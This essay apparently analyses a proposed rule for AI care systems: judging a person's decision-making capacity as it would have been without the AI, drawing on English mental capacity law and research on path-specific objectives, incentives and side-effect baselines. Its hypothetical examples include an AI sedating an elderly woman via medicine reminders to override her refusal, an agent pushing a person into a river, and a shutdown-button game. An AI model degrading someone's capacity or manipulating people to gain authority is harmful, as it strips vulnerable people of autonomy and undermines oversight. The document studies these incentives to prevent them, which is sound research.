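# Judging a person's decision-making capacity as if an AI system had not influenced it

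## The proposal and the incentive it is meant to remove

A person has decision-making capacity for a particular decision at a particular time if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Doctors, carers and courts generally have to let an adult with capacity make her own choice, even one they think foolish. If she lacks capacity, they may decide for her, in her interests.

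An AI system that plans someone's care or manages her money could follow the same division, respecting the choices of capable people and acting for the good of people who lack capacity. But the system may also be able to affect whether a person has capacity. If it rates her decision as bad and can override it only if she lacks capacity, it has an incentive to weaken her capacity. One proposed remedy is to judge her capacity as it would have been if the AI had not acted, so that the system gains no authority over her by confusing her.

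### The legal test of capacity

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the single statute on decision-making capacity in England and Wales, is a convenient model because its parts are explicit. Under the Act, everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes that she lacks it. They must try all practicable ways of helping her to decide before treating her as unable to, and they may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice.

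In the Supreme Court's 2021 decision *A Local Authority v JB*, Lord Stephens compared the Act's approach with two alternatives. An "outcome" test looks at the content of the decision, so a person who rejects conventional wisdom fails it. A "status" test judges capacity by category, such as age or diagnosis. The Act uses a functional test, which concerns how the person reaches her decision. She is unable to decide if she cannot understand the relevant information, cannot retain it, cannot use or weigh it, or cannot communicate a decision by any means. The bar is not high, since retaining the information for a short period can be enough, and blinking an eye for yes or no can count as communication.

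Even if she fails the functional test, she lacks capacity only if her inability results from an impairment or disturbance in the way her mind or brain works. Stephens required a "clear causative nexus" between the impairment and the inability. According to Mondaq's *lack of capacity to engage in sexual relations*, the Court of Appeal later allowed an appeal by a man known as ZX because the lower court had looked only for a "connection". Stephens also held that the inability must be considered before its cause. The official Code of Practice, which dates from 2007, wrongly reverses this order, and *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen, 2025) warns practitioners not to follow the Code on this point.

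This causal inquiry covers only whether the impairment caused the inability. Who or what caused the impairment is irrelevant to the Act's definition. The impairment can be temporary, and the official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* include "even a toxic confusional state" among the conditions that may qualify. On that reading, a woman whom somebody has drugged lacks capacity in the same sense as a woman with dementia. Other law deals with the person who drugged her, and the courts handle pressure from relatives and others separately.

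A finding of incapacity covers one decision at one time. In *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor*, Cobb (2025) considered six questions of capacity about a 31-year-old woman with a mild intellectual disability, whom he calls Stitch, ranging from where she should live to her use of social media. By April 2021 the parties to earlier proceedings accepted that she could decide on her residence and care. By May 2023 a psychiatrist thought she could also decide about contact with other people and the internet, but still could not conduct litigation or manage her property and finances. Her support staff had new doubts almost as soon as those proceedings ended, and the council went back to court in May 2024.

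Stitch's history also suggests how far capacity depends on what other people do. She gained it after a long programme of practical education, with help from an occupational therapist and a psychologist. Influence of that kind can presumably run downwards as well, and an AI system in daily contact with someone would have many chances to exert it. (The law does not count unlimited support. Cobb thought that a choice which a person can make capably only inside a continuous and largely compulsory framework of protection is not one that she makes for herself.)

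### Why the verdict works as a gate

Cobb describes the finding on capacity as the "crucial jurisdictional gateway" to the court's powers. Most decisions never reach a court. For those, section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects a carer who takes reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity, reasonably believes that she does, and reasonably believes that the act is in her best interests. The carer is then in the same position, for most legal purposes, as if she had had capacity and had consented. Without consent or that protection, moving someone out of her house could amount to battery or false imprisonment.

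A person's refusal is decisive while she has capacity. Once she lacks it, the decision-maker must consider her wishes along with her beliefs and values, the views of family and carers, and the chance that she will regain capacity. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, the decision-maker then applies an objective test of her best interests rather than asking what she would have chosen. Although the Supreme Court has since put more emphasis on seeing matters from her point of view, as Ruck Keene and colleagues point out, her refusal is still not binding.

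Officials cannot use the presumption of capacity to avoid assessing a person's capacity. In *TDB v London Borough of Haringey*, reported in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered how councils assess people's need for care. Lord Justice Baker held that when there is reason to doubt a person's capacity, a qualified professional must assess it before the council completes the needs assessment. He reasoned partly that a council must respect an adult's refusal of a needs assessment only if she has the capacity to refuse.

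Human assessors feel drawn towards the verdict that would let them help. Cobb took care not to let his own view of good decision-making drive his finding, and he quoted another judge's image of "the tail of welfare" wagging "the dog of capacity". In *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence*, MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that doctors' personal values shape their judgments of capacity, and add that there is no gold standard for checking those judgments. They nonetheless expect AI to become useful soon for screening patients, which would bring AI systems close to the decision about capacity.

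A biased assessor gets the facts about a person wrong, but an AI system that can affect the person can change those facts by causing the person to lack capacity before the assessment. Better assessment doesn't prevent this, because even an honest and careful assessor will correctly find that the person lacks capacity, which allows the system's preferred plan to go ahead.

### Two rules and a worked example

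To *override* someone is to act for her good against her decision or without it. The *current-capacity rule* allows an AI system to override a person who lacks capacity now, whatever the cause. The *baseline-capacity rule* allows it to override her only if she would have lacked capacity had the AI not acted.

Suppose a 78-year-old woman lives alone, has capacity, and refuses to move into care. An AI system arranges her support at home. It scores her staying at home as 4 and her moving into care as 10. It could also impair her capacity, for example by changing the times of her medicine reminders so that she is drowsy and confused for most of the day, but doing this would lower its score by 1.

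| What the AI does | Score under the current-capacity rule | Score under the baseline-capacity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone and respects her refusal | 4 | 4 |
| Degrades her capacity, then overrides her | 10 − 1 = 9 | Forbidden |
| Degrades her capacity, but she stays at home | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

Under the current-capacity rule, the AI gets its highest available score, 9, by taking away the woman's decision-making capacity. Under the baseline-capacity rule, her refusal stands because she would have had capacity without the AI's interference. Impairing her capacity then scores 3, so the AI does better by leaving her alone, which scores 4.

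Under the current-capacity rule, the AI can have an incentive to degrade her even if the attempt might fail. If the attempt works with probability *q*, the AI's average score from trying is 3 + 6*q*, which exceeds 4 when *q* is above one in six. A designer could keep this rule and add a heavier penalty for degrading people, but the total deduction in this example would have to exceed 6, the gap between the two outcomes, and it would have to be larger wherever the AI expected to gain more. The penalty would also have to cover every way of degrading someone. Under the baseline-capacity rule, any deduction is enough, however good the AI takes the move to be, so the designer doesn't have to estimate how large it should be.

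The rule removes a reason for the AI system to degrade the person's decision-making capacity, but it doesn't add a reason not to. If degrading it has no downside at all for the system, the system has no reason to prefer either option.

The proposal also removes only the incentive that depends on overriding the person's decision. Suppose a drowsy woman makes fewer demands, so the AI scores her staying at home drowsy as 6 instead of 4. After a 1-point penalty for making her drowsy, the AI scores 5, compared with 4 for leaving her alone. It therefore still has an incentive to impair her, even if she stays at home.

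A real move into a care home might also involve the law on deprivation of liberty, which the Supreme Court changed in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment*, a person who lacks capacity can now validly consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive her of liberty by showing that she is content with them. The Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, confirmed in its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* that the requirements of the Mental Capacity Act have not changed, so the capacity test in the example still applies. But an AI system that could make someone content as well as confused might now face one fewer safeguard.

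### Causing incapacity and exploiting it

"Had the AI not acted" describes a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if some specified thing had been different. The *baseline* is the course of events specified for the comparison, which in the example is the woman's life without the altered reminders.

A system has a *control incentive* over something when changing that thing is a means to a higher score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a test for this from earlier work on causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it directly affects. A control incentive is possible only where a chain of arrows leads from the system's action, through the thing in question, to its score. Under the current-capacity rule, such a chain runs from the altered reminders to the woman's capacity, then to the permission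 to override, and then to the 10 points. The baseline-capacity rule breaks this chain by removing the arrow from her actual capacity to the permission. In the variant with the less demanding woman, another chain remains, through the effort of looking after her.

A *side effect* is a change that the AI causes but does not gain from. If the AI moves a reminder because the pharmacist asked it to, and the woman becomes confused, her confusion is a side effect as long as the score does not depend on it.

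These terms distinguish three ways a system can benefit from incapacity. It can cause the incapacity in order to override the woman, as in the table. It can cause it by accident, find her confused, and override her then. Or it can exploit incapacity that it had no part in causing, such as delirium from an infection. Under the current-capacity rule, the AI gets its 10 points in the last two cases, with none deducted for degrading her capacity. The baseline-capacity rule, taken literally, forbids the override after the accident, because she would have been capable without the AI. It allows the override after the infection, as intended, since somebody has to act for people who cannot decide. Another rule has to restrain the AI in that case. A decision-maker under the Act must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity and when, in case the decision can wait. An AI system that hurried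 to complete the move before the delirium cleared would breach that duty even though it satisfied the baseline-capacity rule.

An agent trained not to gain from influencing a person can still exploit influence it has by accident. Farquhar and colleagues built a toy problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent did so and earned the 10 points. An agent they trained to disregard whatever it might gain by changing the person's position (a path-specific objective) took the long route. When they made this agent act at random one time in ten, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by mistake and then deliberately took the short route, and its average score rose from 1 to 1.43.

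Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to the world as it finds it. It looks much worse with capacity, because the system would be moving a woman out of her home on the basis of confusion it had caused. The toy agent behaves this way because it takes the person's current position as given each time it makes a decision. A baseline-capacity rule would likewise let the AI benefit from its accidents if the baseline were reset at every step, but not if the original baseline were kept.

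That paper appears to be the closest published work to the proposal, but it is mainly about people's preferences, where the standard worry is that a recommender system will make its users' tastes more predictable. There is often no agreed ranking of preferences, whereas the law treats having capacity as better than lacking it and requires others to help a person towards it. The recommender also benefits when people come to want what it can easily supply, while the care system benefits when the woman's wishes stop being binding. Results about preferences therefore need a separate argument before they can be applied to capacity, and that argument can fail at particular points.

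The case for the baseline-capacity rule depends on three questions. The first is whether the rule removes the incentive to degrade people's capacity once a system has many possible actions and many routes to a higher score. The second is which baseline to use, since "had the AI not acted" could refer to the latest step or to the whole time since someone switched the system on. The third is whether anyone can know that baseline. An assessor can ask the 78-year-old woman what she understands about the move, but can't directly test what she would have understood without the AI.

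## Theory: rewarding an AI as if the person's capacity had not been touched

The example of the 78-year-old woman compared the two rules using only three options. A working care system would have thousands, including every reminder, phone call and change to the shopping list, and nobody could say in advance which of them might impair her capacity. A designer therefore needs a method that works without a list of harmful actions. Farquhar and colleagues propose one that scores each action during training as if it had left a chosen part of the world untouched, so the agent has nothing to gain by interfering with that part.

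### Diagrams and the test for an incentive

The method starts from a *causal influence diagram*. The chain of arrows from the altered reminders to the AI's score is a simple example. One variable is the agent's decision, one or more make up its utility (the score it maximises), and the rest describe the world. Each variable except the decision has a function that computes its value from the variables pointing to it and from chance. A modeller can use these functions to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

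*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects test results both directly and by changing attendance. A modeller can compute what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. This is a *nested counterfactual*, and it isolates the part of the decision's effect that comes through changes in attendance.

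The formal definition of a control incentive uses the same device. An agent has a control incentive over a variable X if, under every optimal policy, it could face a situation in which its expected utility would change if X took the value that some other action would have produced, while the agent's own action stayed the same. The definition limits X to values that the agent's actions would produce because an earlier version, which let the modeller set X to any value, gave a chess program an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation even if the program had no way to cause it.

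If the diagram has no chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility, we can rule out an incentive over X without knowing the functions. Attendance lies on such a chain. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot affect illness, so she has no control incentive over it. Everitt and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that this test is sound and complete, so it rules out an incentive whenever the arrows alone are enough to do so.

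The test is much weaker in the other direction. A chain of arrows shows that some set of functions would create an incentive, but the actual functions may not. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which concerns people's power to overrule an AI system, adds that honest and manipulative influence both pass the test. A system that does better when people overrule it less can earn their trust or capture them, and both work through the same variable. Only analyzing the paths separately can distinguish them, and someone still has to establish independently that the manipulative path is available and would benefit the system.

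Capacity has the same ambiguity. An AI can affect its score through the woman's capacity by explaining the care home in short sentences, so that she can weigh the move, or by making her drowsy. A designer who wants to discourage only the drowsiness has to decide which paths count.

One way to choose which paths to cut is by time. *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes agents that optimise only the current step's reward plus an overseer's approval of that step. By the graphical test, such an agent has a control incentive over the current state and its rewards but not over later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has incentives over all of them. A care system trained this way would have no incentive to confuse the woman this week in order to move her next week, or to protect her capacity for next week, unless the overseer's approval rewarded doing so.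 If the confusion and the move fell within one step, the incentive to confuse her would remain. Because cutting by time leaves an incentive for fast harm and discards some slow benefits, a designer concerned with capacity may prefer to cut the paths that run through capacity itself.

### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate state* if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. They say the reward may be hard to write because people have no acceptable ranking of the outcomes, or because the designers cannot describe that ranking. The state may also be the mechanism that enforces the reward. The law may forbid the reward, or the designers may want to keep roles apart, as when judges apply the law without regard to its political consequences.

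Preferences are usually treated as delicate because they lack a ranking, which hardly applies to capacity. Two of the other reasons do apply. The woman's refusal enforces the limit on the AI's authority, so a system that removes her capacity also removes that enforcement. The law also uses capacity to divide authority between her and her carers, and the system should not be able to change that division. Capacity therefore seems to qualify as delicate, though not for the usual reason.

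A *path-specific objective* counts an action's effect on utility along chosen paths only, compared with a default action. In the version for delicate state, Farquhar and colleagues delete every arrow that leads from the agent's present and later actions, or from the rest of the world, into the delicate state. No chain then runs from the action through the delicate state to the utility, so by the graphical test the agent has no control incentive over it. Their Proposition 1 states what the agent maximises as a result. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice of action, it is

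*U*(*a*, π, *Z*(ā), ε)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the care example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | The action under evaluation | Altering the medicine reminders |
| ā | The default action | Leaving the reminders alone |
| π | The policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards | Moving her into care if it has permission |
| *Z*(ā) | The delicate state as it would have been under the default action | Her capacity with the reminders unaltered |
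| ε | Everything left to chance | Whether she catches an infection |
| *U* | Total utility | Points for where she lives, less costs |

In the formula, the agent takes action *a* and its consequences follow, except that the delicate state has the value it would have had under ā. In the original example, altering the reminders scores 3 and leaving them alone scores 4, the same as under the baseline-capacity rule.

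Chance enters both courses of events in the same way. If she catches an infection that would have made her delirious whatever the AI did, *Z*(ā) includes the delirium, and the AI may act on it. The objective therefore ignores only the AI's effect on her capacity, and doesn't hold her capacity fixed or penalise every change in it.

The designer needs an estimate of *Z*(ā) that does not depend on anything the action affects. Suppose an assessor estimates the woman's baseline from her neighbours' impressions of her this week. If the AI has already made her drowsy, the neighbours will remember her as drowsy, and the action will again affect the score.

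The default must also be chosen, and an early version of the idea shows why it should not come from the AI's own usual behaviour. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) credits the idea to Chris Olah. The aim was an AI that maximises its reward signal but ignores any effect that runs through the program computing the reward, so that it has no reason to rewrite the program. Taylor held the ignored channel at the probabilities that the AI's own mixture of actions would produce, then required each action in the mixture to be the best available given those probabilities.

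In one of Taylor's games, an AI can shut down, press its own shutdown button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (after which the button gets pressed), or destroy the button and make 9. If the button stays unpressed, the AI scores one point per paperclip. If the button is pressed, it scores 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself and nothing for the other two actions. No single action satisfies the requirement, and the only solution is to choose at random between shutting down and making 10 paperclips, with equal probability given these scores. The AI never tampers with the button, but half the time it takes the action that gets the button pressed.

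Farquhar and colleagues require a default that doesn't depend on the policy currently in training. If a system routinely made its clients drowsy and used that routine as the default, it would record them all as people who would have lacked capacity even without its influence.

Two later proposals used counterfactuals in learning and enforcing rewards. Farquhar and colleagues describe Everitt and others' *counterfactual reward* as running a different policy in a model and using the reward function that results, so that the agent gains nothing by tampering with the real one. Armstrong and others suggested in 2020 a reward function that depends on what would have happened if the agent had taken no actions. The baseline-capacity rule closely resembles this second proposal, except that the counterfactual determines the permission to override a person instead of the reward function.

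### Which routes to cut

Proposition 1 cuts every route into the delicate state. If a designer applies it directly to capacity, a *full cut*, the whole score depends on baseline capacity, including the part that measures the woman's welfare. The baseline-capacity rule makes a narrower, *permission-only cut*. It uses baseline capacity only to decide whether overriding her is permitted, so her welfare still depends on her actual capacity. Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss the choice between these cuts, because they treat the delicate state as something nobody should reward in either direction.

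The difference appears when the AI has to do something that affects capacity. Suppose the woman's medicines have changed and the AI must set new reminder times. A convenient schedule needs no extra visits but makes her drowsy enough to lack capacity. A careful schedule keeps her alert but needs extra visits, which take off 0.5 points. Drowsiness takes 2 points off her welfare wherever she lives. Without the AI, a nurse would have set the times and the woman would have kept her capacity. As before, staying at home scores 4 and care scores 10, and the AI moves her whenever it has permission.

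| Design | Convenient schedule | Careful schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-capacity rule | 10 − 2 = 8 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | Drowsy, and moved into care |
| Full cut | 4 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | Drowsy, at home |
| Permission-only cut | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | Alert, at home |

Under the full cut, the AI has no reason to make her drowsy, but it also has no reason to give up half a point to keep her alert. That fits badly with a law that requires all practicable help before anyone treats her as unable to decide. The permission-only cut keeps the reward for protecting her and still denies the AI the 6 points it would gain from the move.

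The permission-only cut has its own weakness, because it relies on the welfare score being right. Let *c* be what the AI loses by degrading her, apart from any effect on her welfare, and *v* the welfare that the score deducts when she loses capacity. Under the current-capacity rule, the AI gains by degrading her whenever *c* + *v* is less than 6. Under the permission-only cut, it gains only if *c* + *v* is negative, and under the full cut only if *c* is negative. The full cut doesn't depend on *v*, so a mistake in the welfare score does no harm there. In the earlier variant, where a drowsy woman made fewer demands and scored 6 at home, *v* was −2 and *c* was 1, so the AI still gained by degrading her under the permission-only cut.

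Capacity may affect the score in other ways. For example, a confused woman may stop complaining, or stop asking her daughter to cancel the service. With the permission-only cut, the designer has to find each harmful path from capacity to the score, while with the full cut the designer has to find the paths from the AI's actions to capacity.

As a compromise, the designer could use baseline capacity in every part of the reward except one explicit term that rewards actual capacity. The AI would then gain nothing from the saved effort and the missing complaints, but would still lose reward if the woman lost capacity. However, this deliberately restores a control incentive over capacity, and it works only if the designer can define better capacity. An AI might keep the woman's measured capacity high by steering her away from hard decisions. Farquhar and colleagues devised their method to avoid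 writing such a reward, and they say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

### Accidents and the ice-cream problem

In the ice-cream problem, the trained agent would not push the person into the river to open the short route, but it took that route if he was already there. Both choices follow from the default, for which Farquhar and colleagues used the simplest option, the person's position at the moment of decision. When he is on the path, the agent evaluates "push him, then take the short route" as though he were still on the path after the push. The short route then achieves nothing, so the plan is worth 0, and the agent takes the long route, which is worth 1. When he is already in the river, however he got there, the same calculation treats him as staying there, so the agent takes the short route, which is worth 10.

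This responsiveness was an early goal. A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* asked for an AI that reacts to events correlated with a channel without trying to influence the channel. A care system needs this ability because it has to respond when an infection makes someone delirious.

Farquhar and colleagues also scored the agents on a corrected measure that subtracts 11 points for each push. The ordinary agent gets 10 − 11 = −1 and the trained agent gets 1. The trained agent that sometimes acts at random gets 0.9, which is more than it would get if it refused to use the short route after an accident. The measure thus treats exploiting the accident as the best response once it has happened. That may be fair for a path that is now empty, but for a woman whose confusion the AI caused, a suitable measure would also withhold the 10 points for moving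 her.

The error-prone agent's uncorrected score was higher than the reliable one's, which raises another concern. Neither agent had an incentive to push anyone, but a company that compared their actual results and kept the better performer would keep the one that had more accidents. Such selection could favour systems that often confuse their clients, even though each system's own objective gives it no reason to. Keeping the original baseline would prevent a system from gaining from its accidents, but anyone selecting between systems would have to apply that baseline too.

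### Influence without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to harm something may still harm it. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it, and their method is safe only for stable states. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right spots but survives random fumbling, or even being used as a mallet. In their recommender simulation, by contrast, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

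They think stability is plausible for systems that can be isolated, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. An example can disprove stability, but proving it seems hard. For many of the people a care system would serve, capacity looks unstable. The 78-year-old woman can lose hers if a tablet is badly timed. Stitch's changed over a few years with the education and support around her. A healthy adult's capacity to choose a phone contract is presumably more robust, so the method may be safest for the people who least need a care system.

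Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that an AI's influence on a person can be systematic. In their example, an AI in a mobile game tries to sell expensive weapons to new players by choosing their opponents. A player who loses to someone with a flashy sword may overvalue that sword. The designers try to prevent this by predicting purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. This works if the flashy sword and the plain one work the same way, because the player then learns the same skills from either opponent and only the ranking differs.

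The fix can fail if the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace now ranks maces higher and has also begun to learn how to use one. To apply the fix, the AI must predict what someone with the new skill and the old ranking would buy, but its data include no such player. The data fit equally well whether players buy maces because they rank them higher or because they have learned to use them. If the AI learns a model in which skill explains the purchases, resetting the ranking doesn't change its predictions, and it continues to push maces.

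A care system could go wrong in the same way if it learns from past cases to predict who will move into care, using each client's capacity and records of missed meals. A schedule that makes clients drowsy takes away their capacity and also causes them to miss meals. If the model attributes the moves to missed meals, it will predict a move even after the designer sets capacity back to its baseline value, so the schedule will still score well. A fixed rule that grants permission based only on baseline capacity is harder to get around than a learned prediction. But the rule covers only moves that need the AI's permission, and a son worried by the missed meals might arrange a move himself.

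Armstrong and Gorman expect rare cases to cause problems even when there is plenty of data. The few players who face a mace and keep their old ranking may be unusual in other ways, and the AI would base its approach to everyone on them. Similarly, the few clients who stay clear-headed on a sedating schedule may tolerate sedatives unusually well.

In the discussion under the post, one of the criticised authors agreed that an agent can influence a variable even without a control incentive. They had renamed the concept an *instrumental* control incentive to distinguish using a variable as a means from affecting it as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than side effects, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, later added the *impact incentive*, which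 covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable whether or not it gains by doing so. A designer can use a graphical test to find such an incentive, but still has to remove it.

Another commenter, who had designed similar agents, defended the method as a partial remedy. Suppose a website suggests five posts in turn. Users click on a cat post half the time and on a first panda post 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who clicks on a panda post becomes certain to click on all later ones. Five panda posts then get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 1. An ordinary agent would choose pandas, because changing users brings more clicks later, while an agent that ignores its effect on opinions chooses cats. The same commenter conceded that if every available post changes opinions, they will change even if the agent ignores its effect on them.

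These replies do little to weaken Armstrong and Gorman's objection. It is strongest when a learned model has to make predictions about combinations that never occur, and much weaker when the designer can compute the baseline directly, as in a simulation.

### What experiments cannot settle

The last difficulty is measurement. A quantity is *identifiable* from experiments if perfect experimental data would determine its value. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when this holds for effects along chosen paths. The effect is not identifiable if there is what they call a *recanting witness*, a variable that the action affects along a path that counts, and that affects the outcome along one path that counts and another that does not. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains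 the name: along one path the witness behaves as if the treatment had happened, and along the other it "changes the story" and behaves as if it had not.

In a simplified example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. To measure AZT's effect on survival while ignoring only the antibiotics' response to AZT, an investigator would need pneumonia to be present for its direct effect on survival but absent for its effect on antibiotics, so this effect is not identifiable. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so AZT's effect on survival ignoring the painkillers' response is identifiable.

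Farquhar and colleagues state this condition backwards, writing that an effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable. Avin and colleagues prove that an effect cannot be identified if there is a witness and, in models without hidden common causes, can be identified if there is none. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also states the condition this way. The error appears to be a stray negation, and it doesn't affect the 2022 paper's conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues identify a witness in their diagram, the non-delicate state after the first action, and correctly conclude that their effects are not identifiable from experiments beyond a single step.

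When applied to capacity, the theorem poses the greatest problem for the permission-only cut. Under this cut, the AI's action affects the woman's capacity, and the path from her actual capacity to her welfare counts, but the path from her capacity to the permission does not. Her capacity is therefore a recanting witness. The full cut avoids this problem in the simplest one-step diagram, where the only cut arrow comes directly from the action. But if the AI acts through drowsiness, which lowers both her welfare and her capacity, drowsiness becomes the recanting witness.

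In their proof, Avin and colleagues construct two models that give the same results in every possible experiment. If we take the models to be about decision-making capacity, each has three equally large groups of clients.

| Group | Model 1: without AI → with AI | Model 2: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First third | Lacks capacity → has it | Has capacity → has it |
| Second third | Has capacity → lacks it | Has capacity → lacks it |
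| Last third | Has capacity → lacks it | Lacks capacity → lacks it |

Under either model, a randomised trial would find that two-thirds of people have capacity without the AI and one-third have it with the AI. In Model 1, everyone who lacks capacity with the AI would have had it without it, so under the baseline-capacity rule the AI may override none of them. In Model 2, half of those who lack capacity with the AI would also have lacked it without it, and the AI may override that half. No trial can show which model is correct, because each person can be observed only with the AI or only without it.

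Sometimes a designer can train a system without knowing which model is true. In the schedule example, drowsiness lowers the score by 2 points both at home and in care, and the AI moves everyone it is allowed to move. The average score then depends only on the share of people who would have capacity without the AI and the share who have it with the AI, and a trial can measure both. If confusion did more harm in an unfamiliar building than at home, the designer would also need to know how far the two groups overlap, and so would again need to know which model is true. Avin and colleagues likewise note that path-specific effects can be identifiable in linear models even with a witness.

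Otherwise the designer has to add assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in a simulated environment one can assume what experiments leave open, and that milder assumptions can sometimes put bounds on the effect. Recent statistical work has not removed the obstacle. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) finds that two of the four path effects in its basic diagram generally cannot be identified without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) identifies one effect in a diagram with a witness, under assumptions that include independence between variables in different counterfactual worlds. But that effect keeps the earlier variable at its untreated value throughout, whereas the permission-only cut needs the woman's capacity both with and without the AI.

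*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) instead redefines the effect so that it is identifiable even with a witness. Part of the motivation is that, under the standard definition, observing an extra variable can make an effect unidentifiable, which seems perverse. The new quantity may be useful for other purposes, but a designer would have to show that it still establishes whether this particular woman would have had capacity if the AI had not acted, since the baseline-capacity rule depends on that.

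## Theory: which "without the AI" to compare with, and what happens over years

The AI had only one chance to interfere with the 78-year-old woman's one decision, so it didn't matter whether the baseline left out the AI's latest action or everything it had ever done. When an AI system interacts with someone for years, these two baselines can give opposite answers. The choice between them matters most when the AI gradually reduces someone's capacity, because each action may make little difference on its own.

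### Three baselines from research on side effects

People who design reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward) met this choice first. They wanted agents that would avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room, without having to list everything breakable. One approach is to reduce the agent's reward whenever the world differs from some baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

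*r* − β*d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* is from *s*′, and β is the weight of the penalty. They compared three choices of *s*′. The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when someone switched the agent on. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

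The starting-state baseline can cause *interference*, in which the agent resists changes that it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't restore the starting state. Under two of the three distance measures that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the dish off the belt.

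With the inaction baseline, the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own good results. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt, where it would break on reaching the end, and gave the agent 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points, and then put the vase back to break.

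The stepwise baseline prevents this, since a vase that is already off the belt stays there if the agent does nothing. But the comparison leaves out the effects of earlier actions. If the agent itself puts a vase on the belt, the vase is intact at that moment with or without the action. When it breaks a few steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent gets no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues corrected for this with *inaction rollouts*. They simulated the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and penalized the agent for the difference. With that correction, the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting in their tests.

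Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recommended the inaction baseline instead in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their new example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase once, when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. After that, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With the inaction baseline, the vase is intact in the comparison world, so the agent gains by closing the door.

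Closing the door is also offsetting, and it is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues proposed to allow all offsetting and rely on the task reward to protect the intended results, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the rescued vase is intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, saw three problems with this. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore other harm; many tasks have no clear end; and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown. They considered offsetting an unsolved problem. Researchers still disagree about which baseline to use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, partly because the inaction baseline can penalize an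 agent repeatedly for one action.

### From a penalty to a permission

The baseline-capacity rule uses the baseline only to check whether the person would have had capacity there. It doesn't hold the AI responsible for every departure from the baseline, so the three faults don't all apply to it in the same form.

A starting-state baseline mostly removes interference. The AI's permission depends on the person's capacity on the first day, so the AI gains no authority by holding back her ageing. But this creates a new fault, because the permission never changes, however ill she becomes.

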